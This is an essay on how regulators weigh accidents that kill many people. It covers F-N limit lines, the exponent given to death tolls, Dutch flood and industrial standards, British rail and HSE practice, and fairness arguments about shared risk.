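Flooding is a harder test, because β is supposed to reflect the risks that the Dutch accept. In *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (2010), Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues estimated the risk in each "dike ring", an area that dikes or high ground protect from flooding. For IJsselmonde, in the densely populated south-west, they put the yearly chance of a flood at 1 in 4,000 and the average toll at 1,341 deaths. They assumed that the toll follows an exponential distribution, which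 makes the standard deviation about 30 deaths a year. Three standard deviations come to 90, while the committee's rule allows 10 for all floods in the country. Either the Dutch accepted far more flood risk than the rule implies, or their dikes were too weak. The country introduced new flood standards in 2017, but the rule cannot be used to decide between these explanations, because its measure of acceptable risk is derived from existing risks.

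The comparison with insurance is also limited because people insure against losses that are large relative to what they own. Economists often assume that the harm of losing a fraction x of one's wealth is 1/(1−x) times the amount lost, so losing a tenth counts as 1.1 times the amount and losing half counts double. If a country of 17 million valued lives this way, an accident that killed 1,000 people would count as 1,000.06 deaths. The extra weight would reach 10% only at about 1.5 million deaths. On this reasoning, a country should give much extra weight to a disaster that kills a large share of its people, but almost none to the accidents the Dutch line was drawn for.

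Insurers' practice does not favour a slope of 2 either. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), two specialists at the reactor company General Atomic in 1981 proposed a limit line for property damage. They thought its slope of −1 was appropriate for commercial practice, and it was consistent with how insurers worked. Insurers would cover at most $300 million of damage, at a frequency of about 1 in 100,000 a year, so the limit resembles a risk-neutral line with a cutoff.

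### When a community cannot recover

The second argument, reported by Jongejan, is that beyond the deaths themselves, larger accidents do increasing damage to a community's ability to function socially and economically. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,100 people and did $138 billion of damage, according to *The use of individual and societal risk criteria within the Dutch flood safety policy*, a longer version of the study by Jonkman and colleagues. That is about $125 million per death. *Risk is more than just a number* (1996), a report by the Health Council of the Netherlands to the Dutch government, states that risk analyses often neglect economic damage and job losses after a serious accident, even though these can be the most important part of the risk.

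If this is right, the harm exponent γ is above 1 for at least some death tolls, though it may vary with the toll. An accident that kills 300 people would destroy a village of 400, but not Rotterdam. The threshold for collapse depends on the share of the community that dies, which a national limit line does not reflect. The argument also does not justify treating 100 deaths as 100 times worse than ten, because few communities collapse at either toll. It fits a harm function that rises in proportion to deaths at first and faster once recovery is in doubt. Whether knock-on harm grows in this way is an empirical question.

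A regulator could also measure the other damage directly. The Swiss line has the same slope as the Dutch one, but it has scales for several kinds of damage. Besides deaths, Jongejan lists injuries, polluted surface water, the duration of groundwater pollution, polluted soil and property damage. Where such losses have their own limits, a regulator has less reason to count them again by giving deaths extra weight.

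The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the argument to a much larger disaster. Rheinberger and Treich quote his example of three environmental problems, each of which the government could eliminate at some specified cost:

- The first has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million people, and otherwise kills nobody.
- The second has a 50% chance of killing 400 people, and otherwise kills nobody.
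- The third is certain to kill 200 people.

Sunstein compares a one-in-a-million chance of losing 200 million people with the certain loss of 200. Each causes 200 expected deaths. He would give priority to the first, because he thinks losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population, would be much more than a million times worse than losing 200. He also worries that governments would often put the less likely but larger loss last.

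Any γ above 1 gives Sunstein's ranking. If γ = 1.2, the first problem is 16 times as bad as the third, and if γ = 2, it is a million times as bad. A harm function that is proportional up to a million deaths and then jumps would also rank the first problem as the worst. The example is a good reason to give extra weight to the collapse of a country, but it has no bearing on whether a chemical plant's limit should have a slope of 1 or 2 between ten deaths and 1,000.

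### What the public and parliament demand

Jonkman and colleagues write that a vast number of small accidents can pass largely unnoticed, while one with many deaths "can shock a nation". They cite psychological research in which dread, or the potential for catastrophe, helps to explain which risks people fear. In 1975 the NRC observed, in a passage that Rheinberger and Treich quote, that the public seems readier to accept many small accidents than rare severe ones, even if the small ones do much more harm overall. On this view, a regulator should share the public's priorities because it spends public money and uses powers granted by a parliament.

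This argument assumes that the public has this preference, but Rheinberger and Treich found that most surveys suggest otherwise. Parliaments have also been inconsistent. Jongejan notes that the Dutch government used a slope of 2 for industrial sites but weighted deaths in proportion to their number in its cost-benefit analyses of flood defences, although floods could kill far more people. If Dutch voters had demanded extra weight for large disasters, flood defences would have been the obvious place to apply it.

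Sunstein's case for precaution takes the opposite view of public opinion. The abstract of *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking precautions against worst cases: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and regulators should distinguish risk, where they know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. The first two are reasons to overrule the public and its representatives, on the grounds that they do too little. In a 2005 book, however, Sunstein argued that rich countries spend too much on preventing unlikely disasters, because people overestimate the probability of events they dread and politicians give in to public demand. Both arguments could be right if people worry too much about vivid hazards and too little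 about remote ones such as climate change, but then public demand would be a poor guide for both kinds.

The first foundation also supports a steep slope less than it may seem to. Someone who neglects the expected value of a catastrophe should count it in full, but a regulator with γ = 1 already does.

Even if the public clearly wanted large accidents to carry extra weight, someone would still have to choose how much. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards faced that choice in 1980, when it proposed the first trial set of numerical safety goals for American reactors. According to the NRC's history, the committee wanted a "small element of risk aversion" to encourage designers to reduce the potential for catastrophe. It set a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths and gave no extra weight to deaths from cancer years later. The coefficient has to be an exponent, since a plain multiplier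 would have raised the weight of one-death accidents just as much. It is the harm exponent γ, not the slope of a limit line.

The table shows how many times worse each death becomes when it is part of a larger accident.

| Deaths in one accident | Weight per death, γ = 1.2 | Weight per death, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 200 million | 46 | 200 million |

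The committee used these weighted deaths in two ways. First, it capped them at a fifth of its limits for delayed cancer deaths. Those limits were at most ten deaths for each 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, with a goal of under two. Pollution from a coal plant generating the same amount would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people. Second, the committee suggested that operators spend up to $5 million to avert one weighted early death. For an accident with 1,000 early deaths, this comes to about $20 million per person. If γ had been 2, it would have been $5 billion per person.

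The NRC left the exponent out of both the draft goals it published for comment in 1982 and the revised version it adopted for a two-year trial in 1983. It had held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. Under both versions, reactor accidents could add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that people near a plant already faced. The NRC also proposed to value safety improvements at $1,000 per man-rem of radiation dose averted, whatever the size of the accident. Two years of consultation did not produce enough demand to keep even a mild extra weight for large accidents, though this does not prove that the public opposed one.

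### A margin for unreliable estimates

The fourth argument is that the calculated frequencies of large accidents are harder to check. It applies even if many deaths in one accident are no worse than the same number spread over several. Jonkman and colleagues note that calculated risks around industrial sites can vary by orders of magnitude, depending on the model and the engineer's judgement. Small accidents happen often enough for engineers to check their estimates, but accidents that kill thousands are usually too rare for this, so a calculated frequency of 1 in a billion a year may be badly wrong.

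Errors in estimating an accident's frequency do not cancel out, even if an assessor's best guess is equally likely to be too high or too low. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If there is a 5% chance that the true frequency is more than ten times the best guess, the average of the possible frequencies is 2.7 times the best guess. If there is a 5% chance that it is more than 100 times the best guess, the average is 50 times the best guess. A regulator who cares only about expected deaths should use the average, and therefore treat very uncertain accidents as more frequent than the best guess implies.

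This can justify a line steeper than 1. If the error factor is ten for accidents with ten deaths and 100 for those with 1,000, the necessary margin grows about 19-fold between the two tolls. Spreading that growth evenly along the line adds 0.6 to the exponent, so α would be about 1.6. A slope of 2 would require the margin to grow tenfold with each tenfold rise in deaths. These error factors are invented, and real ones depend on the hazard. Engineers may know more about the collapse of a common type of dam than about a small leak from a new kind of plant, so the margin should depend on the evidence for each estimate and shrink as the evidence improves. If assessors already report the average instead of the best guess, adding a margin for the same errors counts them twice.

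The American committee dealt with uncertainty mostly without an exponent. It set its limits on average frequencies, which include some of the uncertainty. It also set separate limits on the melting of the reactor's fuel and on a large release of radioactive material once the fuel has melted. Its goal for melting was 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that the frequency was much lower, given the possibility of sabotage, earthquakes and several failures at once. The separate limit on releases meant an operator could not meet the goals just by calculating a very low frequency for melting.

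Some uncertainties are a reason to wait. The Health Council of the Netherlands suggests erring on the side of safety, particularly when the consequences are irreversible. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argues that regulators who do not know how large or likely such harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. Jongejan explains when this makes sense even for someone who is neutral about risk. Suppose a project would earn 10 million euros but has a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss of 100 million. Going ahead earns 5 million on average. If a study could show whether the project is harmful, and waiting for it would reduce the profit to 9 million, then waiting earns 8.55 million on average, because the owner can abandon a harmful project. Jongejan makes explicit that waiting has this advantage only if the harm is irreversible and there is something to learn.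 Otherwise, he argues, too much regulation is as much of an error as too little, and a general bias towards safety is not justified. The option argument is about when to approve a project, so it gives no value for α.

### Where the square came from

Critics can reasonably say that regulators chose a slope of 2 for convenience, and much of the record supports them. According to Jonkman and colleagues, the Dutch first drew the line F(N) = 0.001/N² for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), and later applied it to all major hazardous sites. The line for transporting dangerous goods had the same slope but was ten times as high, at 0.01/N² for each kilometre of route. Jonkman and colleagues used a slope of 2 to compare flood risks because the policy for industrial sites already did.

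The flood committee's rule offers a more principled origin for the slope, but the formula that turns it into a line for single sites seems to have come too late. TU Delft traces the formula to 1998, but the government had already set out its approach to industrial risk in a 1989 memorandum. The derivation probably explained an existing slope instead of producing it. The slope could still be right, because a rule can have a good justification that the people who wrote it did not know about. That justification would have to come from the four arguments, and only the committee's choice of the standard deviation leads to a slope of exactly 2.

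A defender could point out that either slope can identify the most dangerous places. When Jonkman and colleagues repeated their comparison of dike rings with a slope of 1, the eight most dangerous areas stayed the same, although their order changed somewhat. The choice of slope still matters for setting limits, because two lines that start at the same height differ a thousandfold at 1,000 deaths.

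Even a regulator who is convinced that γ = 2 does not have to use a limit line. Jongejan considers a site with two possible accidents, one that kills ten people at a frequency of 1 in 100 a year and one that kills 100 at 1 in 10,000. With γ = 2, each contributes 1 unit of harm a year. Suppose a regulator finds the total of 2 just acceptable and draws a limit line through the site's F-N curve. If the operator then eliminates the larger accident, the harm halves, so the regulator should be willing to let the smaller one happen twice as often. But the line still limits it to almost its old frequency. Keeping the line fixed would be consistent only if 100 deaths were no worse than ten, and people who favour a steep line believe they are worse. Jongejan still regards F-N lines as useful for roughly balancing safety and cost, but a regulator could apply the exponent directly by capping the sum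 of frequency times N^γ over all of a site's accidents.

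## The case for counting every death equally

A regulator who counts every death equally sets the harm exponent γ at 1. The case for this is that people who die in a large accident lose no more than people who die alone, and that money spent on extra protection against large accidents could often save more lives elsewhere. Critics also object to limit lines themselves, because using them can lead to contradictory judgements whatever γ the regulator favours. British regulators and railway companies dropped most of their numerical weights for large accidents in the 2000s, though they still give such accidents some extra weight when judging costs.

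### Dying alone and dying with others

Suppose one passenger dies after falling from a station platform and another dies in a train crash that kills 100 people. Each loses the rest of their life and leaves a grieving family. If γ = 2, the death in the crash counts 100 times as much as the death from the fall, but nothing that happened to either passenger explains the difference.

The same problem arises before anyone has died. Suppose one plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing the only resident of an isolated farmhouse, and another has the same chance of killing 100 people in a town. The farmer and each of the townspeople face the same individual risk. A regulator with γ = 2 would still spend 100 times as much per person to protect the townspeople, only because their neighbours would die with them.

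British safety policy already ignores many differences between victims. In *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* (2013), Jones-Lee and Spackman report that richer people will pay more for safety and older people less, but that the transport department and the rail industry still use the same value for everyone. HSE recommended a common value for all kinds of death except cancer, for which it favoured double that value. Cancer often involves a long illness before death, so the exception reflects something the victim goes through, whereas the number of other people who die does not.

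This argument covers only what the victims and their families lose. Someone who counts deaths equally can still add knock-on harm, such as the cost of closing a railway line, as a separate item.

### The lives that extra weight can cost

From 1994, British Rail used two values for preventing a death. The lower one, £715,330, was the government's figure for roads and applied where passengers or workers had a good deal of control over the risk, as in most accidents that kill one person on a platform. The higher one, £2 million, applied where an accident could affect many people who had little or no control, or where the risk was already high. Jones-Lee and Spackman explain that British Rail relied on expert judgement about six factors, including dread, blame and the potential for catastrophe, so the death toll accounts for only part of the difference between the two values.

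Suppose a railway with these two values has £30 million to spend on one of two safety programmes. The costs per death are invented.

| Programme | Cost per death prevented | Value per death | Decision | Deaths prevented for £30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing train collisions | £1.5 million | £2 million | Accept | 20 |
| Preventing falls from platforms | £750,000 | £715,330 | Reject | 40 |

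The railway funds the programme against collisions, and 20 more people die than if it had funded the platform programme. If it had assigned the same value to every death, whatever that value was, it would have ranked the platform programme first, because that programme prevents each death for half the cost.

British Rail's higher value was only 2.8 times the lower one. With γ = 2, the ratio for an accident that kills 1,000 people would be 1,000.

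The budget argument works only if the money would otherwise be spent on safety. It applies to a railway with a single safety budget, but a chemical company that avoids a £30 million safety measure may pay the money to its shareholders. In that case, the extra weight costs the shareholders money but causes no additional deaths. The example also assumes that collisions do no harm beyond the deaths they cause. If they did further harm as bad as the deaths, the two programmes would be equally good.

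In 2003 the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB), which advises the industry, dropped the higher value and adopted the roads figure for all rail accidents. Jones-Lee and the economist Graham Loomes had found little public support for a premium on large accidents, and campaigners had pressed for equal treatment of road and rail.

### How a limit line can contradict itself

In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that limit lines are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the reasoning in full in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*.

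To apply a limit line, an assessor takes each death toll N and divides the site's frequency F(N) by the frequency the line allows. Evans and Verlander call the largest of these ratios v, and the site passes if v is 1 or less. Someone who used v to choose between sites would pick the one with the lowest maximum ratio. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, and its result depends only on the worst point of each site's F-N curve.

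The old Dutch line, F(N) = 0.001/N², shows what can go wrong. Suppose one site has a single possible accident, which would kill 100 people and has a frequency of 1 in 5 million a year, twice the 1 in 10 million that the line allows. A second site has many possible accidents, and its curve follows the line exactly from one death to 1,000, where it ends.

| | Site with one accident | Site along the whole line |
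|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio to the limit (v) | 2 | 1 |
| Verdict | Fails | Passes |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.00002 | 0.0016 |
| Yearly harm if γ = 2 | 0.0020 | 0.0133 |

The site that passes has 82 times the expected deaths of the site that fails. It also does more harm when harm rises with the square of the death toll. This second comparison addresses the objection that expected deaths are the wrong measure because the Dutch chose a slope of 2 to give large accidents extra weight.

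The site with one accident has a yearly harm of 0.0000002 × 100², or 0.002. At the other site, raising an accident's toll from N−1 to N adds N² − (N−1)², or 2N − 1, to its harm. That site's yearly harm is therefore the sum of (2N − 1) × 0.001/N² from N = 1 to N = 1,000, which is 0.0133, or about 6.7 times the first site's. Leaving out accidents with fewer than ten deaths, as Dutch law did, still gives a factor of five.

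Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious problem. They argued that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should also be just tolerable, because combining them on paper doesn't change the danger. Evans and Høj give an example using the line F(N) = 1/N, which is far more lenient than any real limit but keeps the numbers simple. A system that kills ten people once every ten years is exactly on this line, and so is one that kills 100 people once every 100 years.

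Treating the two systems as one and adding their allowances gives a limit of 2/N. Accidents with ten or more deaths have a combined frequency of 0.11 a year, against an allowance of 0.2, and accidents with 100 or more have a frequency of 0.01, against 0.02. The largest ratio of frequency to allowance is 0.55, so the combined system has nearly half its allowance unused, even though neither system had room for more risk on its own. If the regulator keeps the original line instead, the combined system fails, because 0.11 is above 0.1. The example uses a slope of −1, so the problem affects the British line as well as steeper ones.

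No fixed adjustment of the line would solve this. A limit of 1.1/N would make these two systems just tolerable together, but two identical systems would need a limit of 2/N. The right allowance depends on where each system's curve touches the line, which a regulator cannot know before seeing the curves.

Evans and Verlander would replace the line with a rule from statistical decision theory, minimising expected "disutility", or average harm, which is calculated by multiplying frequency by harm and summing over all accidents. In the example, each system is expected to cause one death a year, so a cap of one death a year for each system and two for the pair gives the same result whether or not the assessor combines them.

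The rule works with any harm function, including N², so the objection to limit lines does not show that every death should count equally. Someone who wants γ = 1 still needs the moral argument or the budget argument.

### Splitting a site to gain a second allowance

Limits that apply to each site separately have another weakness. Suppose a plant has two tanks, each with a 1 in 12.5 million chance a year of an accident that kills 100 people. The combined chance is about 1 in 6 million, which breaks the Dutch limit of 1 in 10 million. If the owner sells one tank to another company and the authority treats the tanks as two sites, both pass. The neighbours are in as much danger as before, but the two sites together are allowed twice the risk.

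A cap on expected deaths has the same weakness if it applies to each site. If a site split in two, HSE's upper boundary of 75,000 expected deaths per million years would apply to each half, allowing 150,000 in total. A rule without allowances, such as one requiring companies to adopt every safety measure whose benefit exceeds its cost, avoids the problem. Under that rule, whether a new valve on one of the tanks is worth buying doesn't depend on who owns the other tank.

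Developers can also split a project near a hazardous site into several smaller applications. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, calls this "salami slicing" and warns that it could lead to inconsistent decisions when an index gives large accidents extra weight. Suppose an accident would kill all 200 residents of a proposed housing estate. With γ = 2, the estate adds 200², or 40,000, units of harm per accident. If the developer instead submits ten applications for 20 residents each, and planners assess each one alone, the total is 10 × 20², or 4,000. With γ = 1, the total is 200 either way, so this kind of splitting gains the developer nothing.

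Planners can prevent this without setting γ at 1, by counting the people who already live nearby. Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA) proposed a similar approach in its *Amendments to Guidance on Technical Land-use Planning* (March 2026). It warned that several similar developments next to each other may create an unacceptable societal risk even if each one is acceptable alone. To judge such cases, it proposed drawing on published methods such as a "scaled risk integral" that HSE developed in 1999. O'Donnell lists that index among those that generally give large accidents extra weight.

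### HSE's weighted index

Before HSE preferred expected deaths, its inspectors used a "risk integral", an index that raises each accident's death toll to a power above 1, multiplies it by the accident's frequency and adds up the results. HSE's rounded boundary values of 500,000 and 2,000 imply a power of about 1.4. That power gives about 520,000 if the upper line ends at 1,000 deaths and 1,900 if the lower one ends at 100. It also makes each death count 2.5 times as much in an accident that kills ten people, and 16 times as much in one that kills 1,000, as in an accident that kills one.

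This index largely meets Evans and Verlander's objection because it sums frequency times harm, which is the kind of measure they recommend. I. L. Hirst discussed the dispute in a 1998 note on F-N curves, expected deaths and weighted indicators of risk. O'Donnell, who worked for HSE, cites Hirst's note in reply to the complaint that F-N curves are poor decision tools, and otherwise sees no significant disadvantage in them. The index was more open to challenge on whether large accidents deserved any extra weight.

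That question came up in 2007, when HSE consulted on how to take account of societal risk around hazardous sites. HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk* summarises the 94 responses. Of those who answered the relevant question, 97% thought societal risk should play a part in controlling such sites. They agreed much less on how to measure it, and one technical issue they raised was whether to include a "scale aversion factor".

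HSE gave the technical questions to an advisory group of specialists from universities, industry and government, whose role it explains in HSE's *Societal Risk*, an introduction to the group's first briefing. O'Donnell describes two studies from this period:

- A review of the literature for HSE in 2008 found little evidence that society is averse to accidents just because they kill many people. People seemed to care more about dread, about who was to blame and about whether an accident was a sign of future danger.
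- A report by the consultancy ERM in 2009 found some support for considering the scale of accidents somewhere in the decision. On balance, however, opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk.

When HSE switched its inspectors to expected deaths, it explained that recent research had "questioned the use of explicit mathematic scale aversion". Its software still calculated the weighted index. HSE had moved the question of an accident's scale from the calculation to the inspector's judgement, without concluding that scale was irrelevant. Extra weight is harder to measure when it is applied by judgement, and inconsistencies are harder to notice.

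### Present practice at British chemical sites

HSE has since withdrawn that guidance, and the F-N curve is again part of the procedure. Neilson and Nicholls's *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* describes a new guideline that regulators and industry planned to publish in the first half of 2026. Neilson is HSE's head of major hazard risk assessment, and Nicholls runs a consultancy.

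Under the guideline, a company first adds up the risks from all its major accident scenarios, draws an F-N curve and compares it with HSE's criteria. It also checks the individual risk to the most exposed people. If either risk is intolerable, the company must review its analysis and check that it has all the appropriate safety measures in place. Once the risks are tolerable, it considers further measures for each scenario and estimates the deaths, serious injuries and environmental damage each would prevent. It then applies an "aversion disproportion factor" and compares costs with benefits.

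Neilson and Nicholls do not give a value for this factor or say whether it rises with the number of deaths. If it does rise, γ is above 1 again and the budget argument applies. If it is the same for all accidents, it makes companies spend more on safety in general without favouring protection against large accidents. British practice therefore still combines a limit line with a sum of expected harm, and the term "aversion" appears in the calculation again.

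### The railways leave public anxiety to ministers

Britain's railway companies distinguished more clearly between counting deaths and responding to public concern. In 2008 RSSB published *Taking Safe Decisions*, which set out the industry's agreed position. Jack explains in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* that the 2008 document separates what the law requires of a company from what the company may choose to do and what the government may impose.

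To decide what the law requires, a company compares the cost of a safety measure with the deaths and injuries it would prevent, valuing each death at about £1.6 million whatever the type of accident. If the cost is higher than the benefit, the company must judge whether the cost is grossly disproportionate, considering the uncertainty of the estimates and the range of possible consequences. Jack, an RSSB director, notes that uncertainty is greatest for rare accidents such as collisions. The Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes were similar in many ways, but the first killed seven people and the second killed 31. A company can therefore be more cautious about collisions without placing a higher value on each death.

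A company may also spend more than the law requires, for instance because a disaster would damage its business. In *Achieving clarity in the requirements and practice for taking safe decisions*, Bearfield (2009) adds that neither this voluntary spending nor new legislation affects the value of preventing a death.

Jack leaves responses to public anxiety to the government, which has a mandate from voters. The rail regulator took the same position in draft guidance in 2009, telling companies they did not need to consider how the public or politicians might react to an accident with many deaths. According to Jack, companies had previously been overcautious at the taxpayer's expense because they feared unfair enforcement after a major accident.

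The government used this freedom in 1999, when it required trains to have a protection system even though a cost-benefit analysis did not support the view that the law already required one. More money per death can therefore still go to preventing large accidents than small ones, but ministers have to take responsibility for the decision. The budget argument applies to them as much as to a railway company, since they could have spent the money on something else.

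Even the legal test may not have been entirely neutral. Jones-Lee and Spackman describe an older rule of thumb from the railway inspectorate for how far costs could exceed benefits. Where individual risk was low, the factor was 1 to 2 if there was no societal risk and 3 if there was some. The regulator did not appear to disagree with it. A company that followed the rule would spend more to prevent a death in a large accident, although the official value per death was the same.

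### Dutch factories and Dutch dikes

The Dutch government's slope of 2 for industrial sites conflicted with its proportional weighting of flood deaths, and Jongejan shows how large the difference is. If one death counts as a loss of €1 million, an accident that kills 100 people is a loss of €100 million on the proportional scale and €10 billion on the squared one. For a flood that kills 1,341 people, the average estimated for IJsselmonde, the proportional figure would be €1.3 billion and the squared figure €1.8 trillion, more than the Dutch economy produces in a year.

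Jongejan points out that the government could remove the inconsistency either by squaring the number of deaths in floods, which might then dominate every decision about dikes, or by no longer giving extra weight to deaths in industrial accidents. He doubts that counting deaths equally would capture the anxiety that large accidents cause. He suggests instead showing decision makers an F-N curve next to the financial results and letting them weigh the two.

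There are good reasons for part of the difference between the policies. The government regulates companies that endanger their neighbours, but it builds dikes itself on behalf of the people behind them. Jongejan also argues that limits should differ where the cost of reducing risk differs, and mentions that Schiphol airport was allowed to exceed the industrial criterion because compliance would have cost too much. Differences in cost are a reason to make some limits stricter than others, but they do not explain why 100 deaths in an explosion should be 10,000 times as bad as one, while 100 deaths in a flood are only 100 times as bad as one.

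The contradiction mostly disappeared in 2024, when the industrial line lost its official status.

### Limit lines as a first check

Defenders of limit lines reply that regulators use them to find sites that need a closer look, and make decisions in other ways. This is partly true. O'Donnell describes a plan in which the position of a site's curve would guide land-use advice only at first. The curve would also show whether most of the risk came from small, frequent accidents or large, rare ones, which a single total does not show. HSE's 50-death criterion picked out about 50 of roughly 1,400 sites, few enough to examine one by one.

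A line works well for a very rough first check. If an assessor knows only the toll and frequency of each site's worst accident, each site is a single point, and a line with a slope of −γ ranks the sites in the same order as expected harm does. Once the assessor has the full curve, the two methods can rank sites differently. The assessor can then calculate expected harm from the same figures with almost no extra work, so convenience is no longer a reason to rely on the line.

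How much a wrong verdict matters depends on what happens next. The Dutch site that fails might only face an unnecessary review. Wrongly passing the other site is worse if scrutiny then ends. In Britain scrutiny should continue, because the ALARP duty still applies below the line. An authority that approves every site below the line without further questions lacks that safeguard.

Some regulators also use the line as more than a first check. Hong Kong's planning committee normally refuses large developments near hazardous installations, and under the procedure Neilson and Nicholls describe, a site must meet the societal risk criteria before the company can consider further measures. When failing the test can stop a project or force a company to change its plant, the line is a decision rule, and Evans and Verlander's objection applies in full. A regulator can keep the F-N curve to see where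 the risk comes from, but should base the decision on expected harm.

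## The case from fairness for accepting rare large accidents

Some economists and philosophers argue from fairness for a harm exponent γ below 1, the value at which every death counts equally. One accident that kills 100 people would then be less bad than 100 accidents that kill one each. If two people face a danger, it seems fairer for them to share the risk than for one to bear all of it. It may also seem fairer if they live or die together than if only one survives. Only the second idea favours large accidents, and it is much less convincing for a chemical plant than for a family.

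### Keeney's conflict between equity and catastrophe aversion

In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney considered a regulator who judges risks by the number of deaths and prefers to spread risk evenly over people. He proved that such a regulator must be willing to gamble on the number of deaths, which conflicts with catastrophe aversion.

Two people, Ann and Bob, are enough to show why. Each arrangement below has one expected death.

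| Arrangement | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die | Variance of toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| A coin picks one victim | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |
| They share one coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 1 |

Suppose the regulator prefers separate coins to Ann's certain death, because the risk is then equal. Write h(1) for the harm of one death and h(2) for the harm of two deaths together, and let no deaths do no harm. Ann's certain death does h(1). Separate coins have an expected harm of ½h(1) + ¼h(2). The regulator's preference therefore means that

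½h(1) + ¼h(2) < h(1), and so h(2) < 2h(1).

Two deaths together must be less than twice as bad as one, so if harm is N^γ, then γ is below 1. The shared toss has an expected harm of ½h(2), which is lower still. A regulator who prefers equal risks must therefore rank highest the arrangement with the greatest chance that both people die.

Smaller inequalities give the same result if the two risks are independent. Suppose Ann's risk is p and Bob's is a smaller q. Moving an amount δ of risk from Ann to Bob, without making Bob's risk larger than Ann's, raises the chance that both die from pq to (p−δ)(q+δ), an increase of δ(p−q−δ). Expected deaths stay the same, so the chance of no deaths rises by the same amount and the chance of exactly one death falls by twice that amount. The transfer is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the number of deaths. For example, if Ann's risk is 1/2 and Bob's is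 1/4, equalising them at 3/8 raises the chance that both die from 8/64 to 9/64.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) distinguishes the fairness of the process that exposes people to risk from the fairness of the resulting deaths. Economists call these *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after the event) equity.

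Fairness before the event requires equal chances. The economist Peter Diamond's standard example is a prize that only one person can have. Tossing a coin for it seems fairer than handing it to Ann, even though one person goes without either way. By this standard, Ann's certain death is unfair and the three arrangements with coins are equally fair. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a shared toss to separate ones.

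Fairness after the event requires equal outcomes. If a coin toss picks which of two people dies, their outcomes always differ. If each person has a separate toss, their outcomes differ half the time. If they share one toss, both die or both live, so the shared toss is the fairest of the three. Rheinberger and Treich note that their definition of a more catastrophic risk resembles the definition of after-the-event equity that Fishburn and Sarin proposed in 1991. Much the same spread of death tolls can therefore count as more catastrophic under one definition and fairer under the other.

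*Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes a sinking boat with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. The skipper can hold a lottery for the two places, in which case two passengers will certainly die, or let all four board, with a 50% chance that the lifeboat sinks and everyone dies. Either way, each passenger has a 50% chance of surviving and the expected number of deaths is two. A skipper who wants to avoid all four dying will hold the lottery, while one who wants the passengers to share the same fate will let them all board.

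Gajdos and colleagues add that people may find death easier to face in company, which could be a reason to send soldiers on patrol in groups. This concern is separate from both individual risk and the death toll. In another of their examples, a factory can choose among three shift rosters for five workers. Every worker's risk is the same under all three rosters, and so is the chance of each death toll, so the F-N curves would be identical. But under one roster a single worker bears the whole 1 in 4 chance of dying alone, while under the other two rosters that chance is divided between two workers.

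### Schelling's four aircraft

The best-known case for sharing a fate is Schelling's example of a family of four choosing among four planes, one of which is defective. If they all board the same plane, none of them can be left bereaved. If they travel as two pairs, there is an even chance that two of them will die and leave the other two behind. Schelling concluded that society should permit and encourage the family to fly together. A mother who had survived an airliner crash gave ABC7 Chicago a similar reason for insisting that her family fly together: "I wouldn't want to live without them" (*Mom, son die in crash; dad, daughter on other flight*, 2009).

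Schelling's conclusion does not require a preference for equality, though. Suppose a life counts as 1, a death counts as 0, and losing the other person reduces a survivor's well-being by b. If exactly one of two people dies, their total well-being is 1 − b. If a single coin toss decides whether both live or both die, the expected total is 1. Someone who adds up well-being prefers the shared toss because it avoids the grief.

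Bereavement is an indirect harm, and it depends more on who dies together than on how many die. An explosion that kills 100 workers from 100 households leaves as many bereaved households as 100 separate accidents would. An explosion that kills 25 entire families of four leaves far fewer close relatives to mourn. Schelling's argument might support giving less weight to the deaths in the second explosion, but a regulator who sees only a toll of 100 cannot tell the two apart.

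### How social welfare functions rank the arrangements

A social welfare function turns the well-being of everyone in a society into a single score. Rheinberger and Treich use several of these functions to rank three of the arrangements for Ann and Bob, leaving out separate coins. They draw on Adler, Hammitt and Treich's comparison of how such functions value reductions in the risk of death. The table adds separate coins and a score for each arrangement, with life worth 1 and death 0. Functions that need a curve to give more weight to the worse off use the square root, as in Bovens's *Evaluating risky prospects* (2014). Only scores in the same row are comparable.

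| Social welfare function | Ann certain to die | Coin picks one | Separate coins | Shared toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Priority to people with poor prospects | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Priority to people who end up badly off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fleurbaey's equal equivalent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Bommier and Zuber's function | 1 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |

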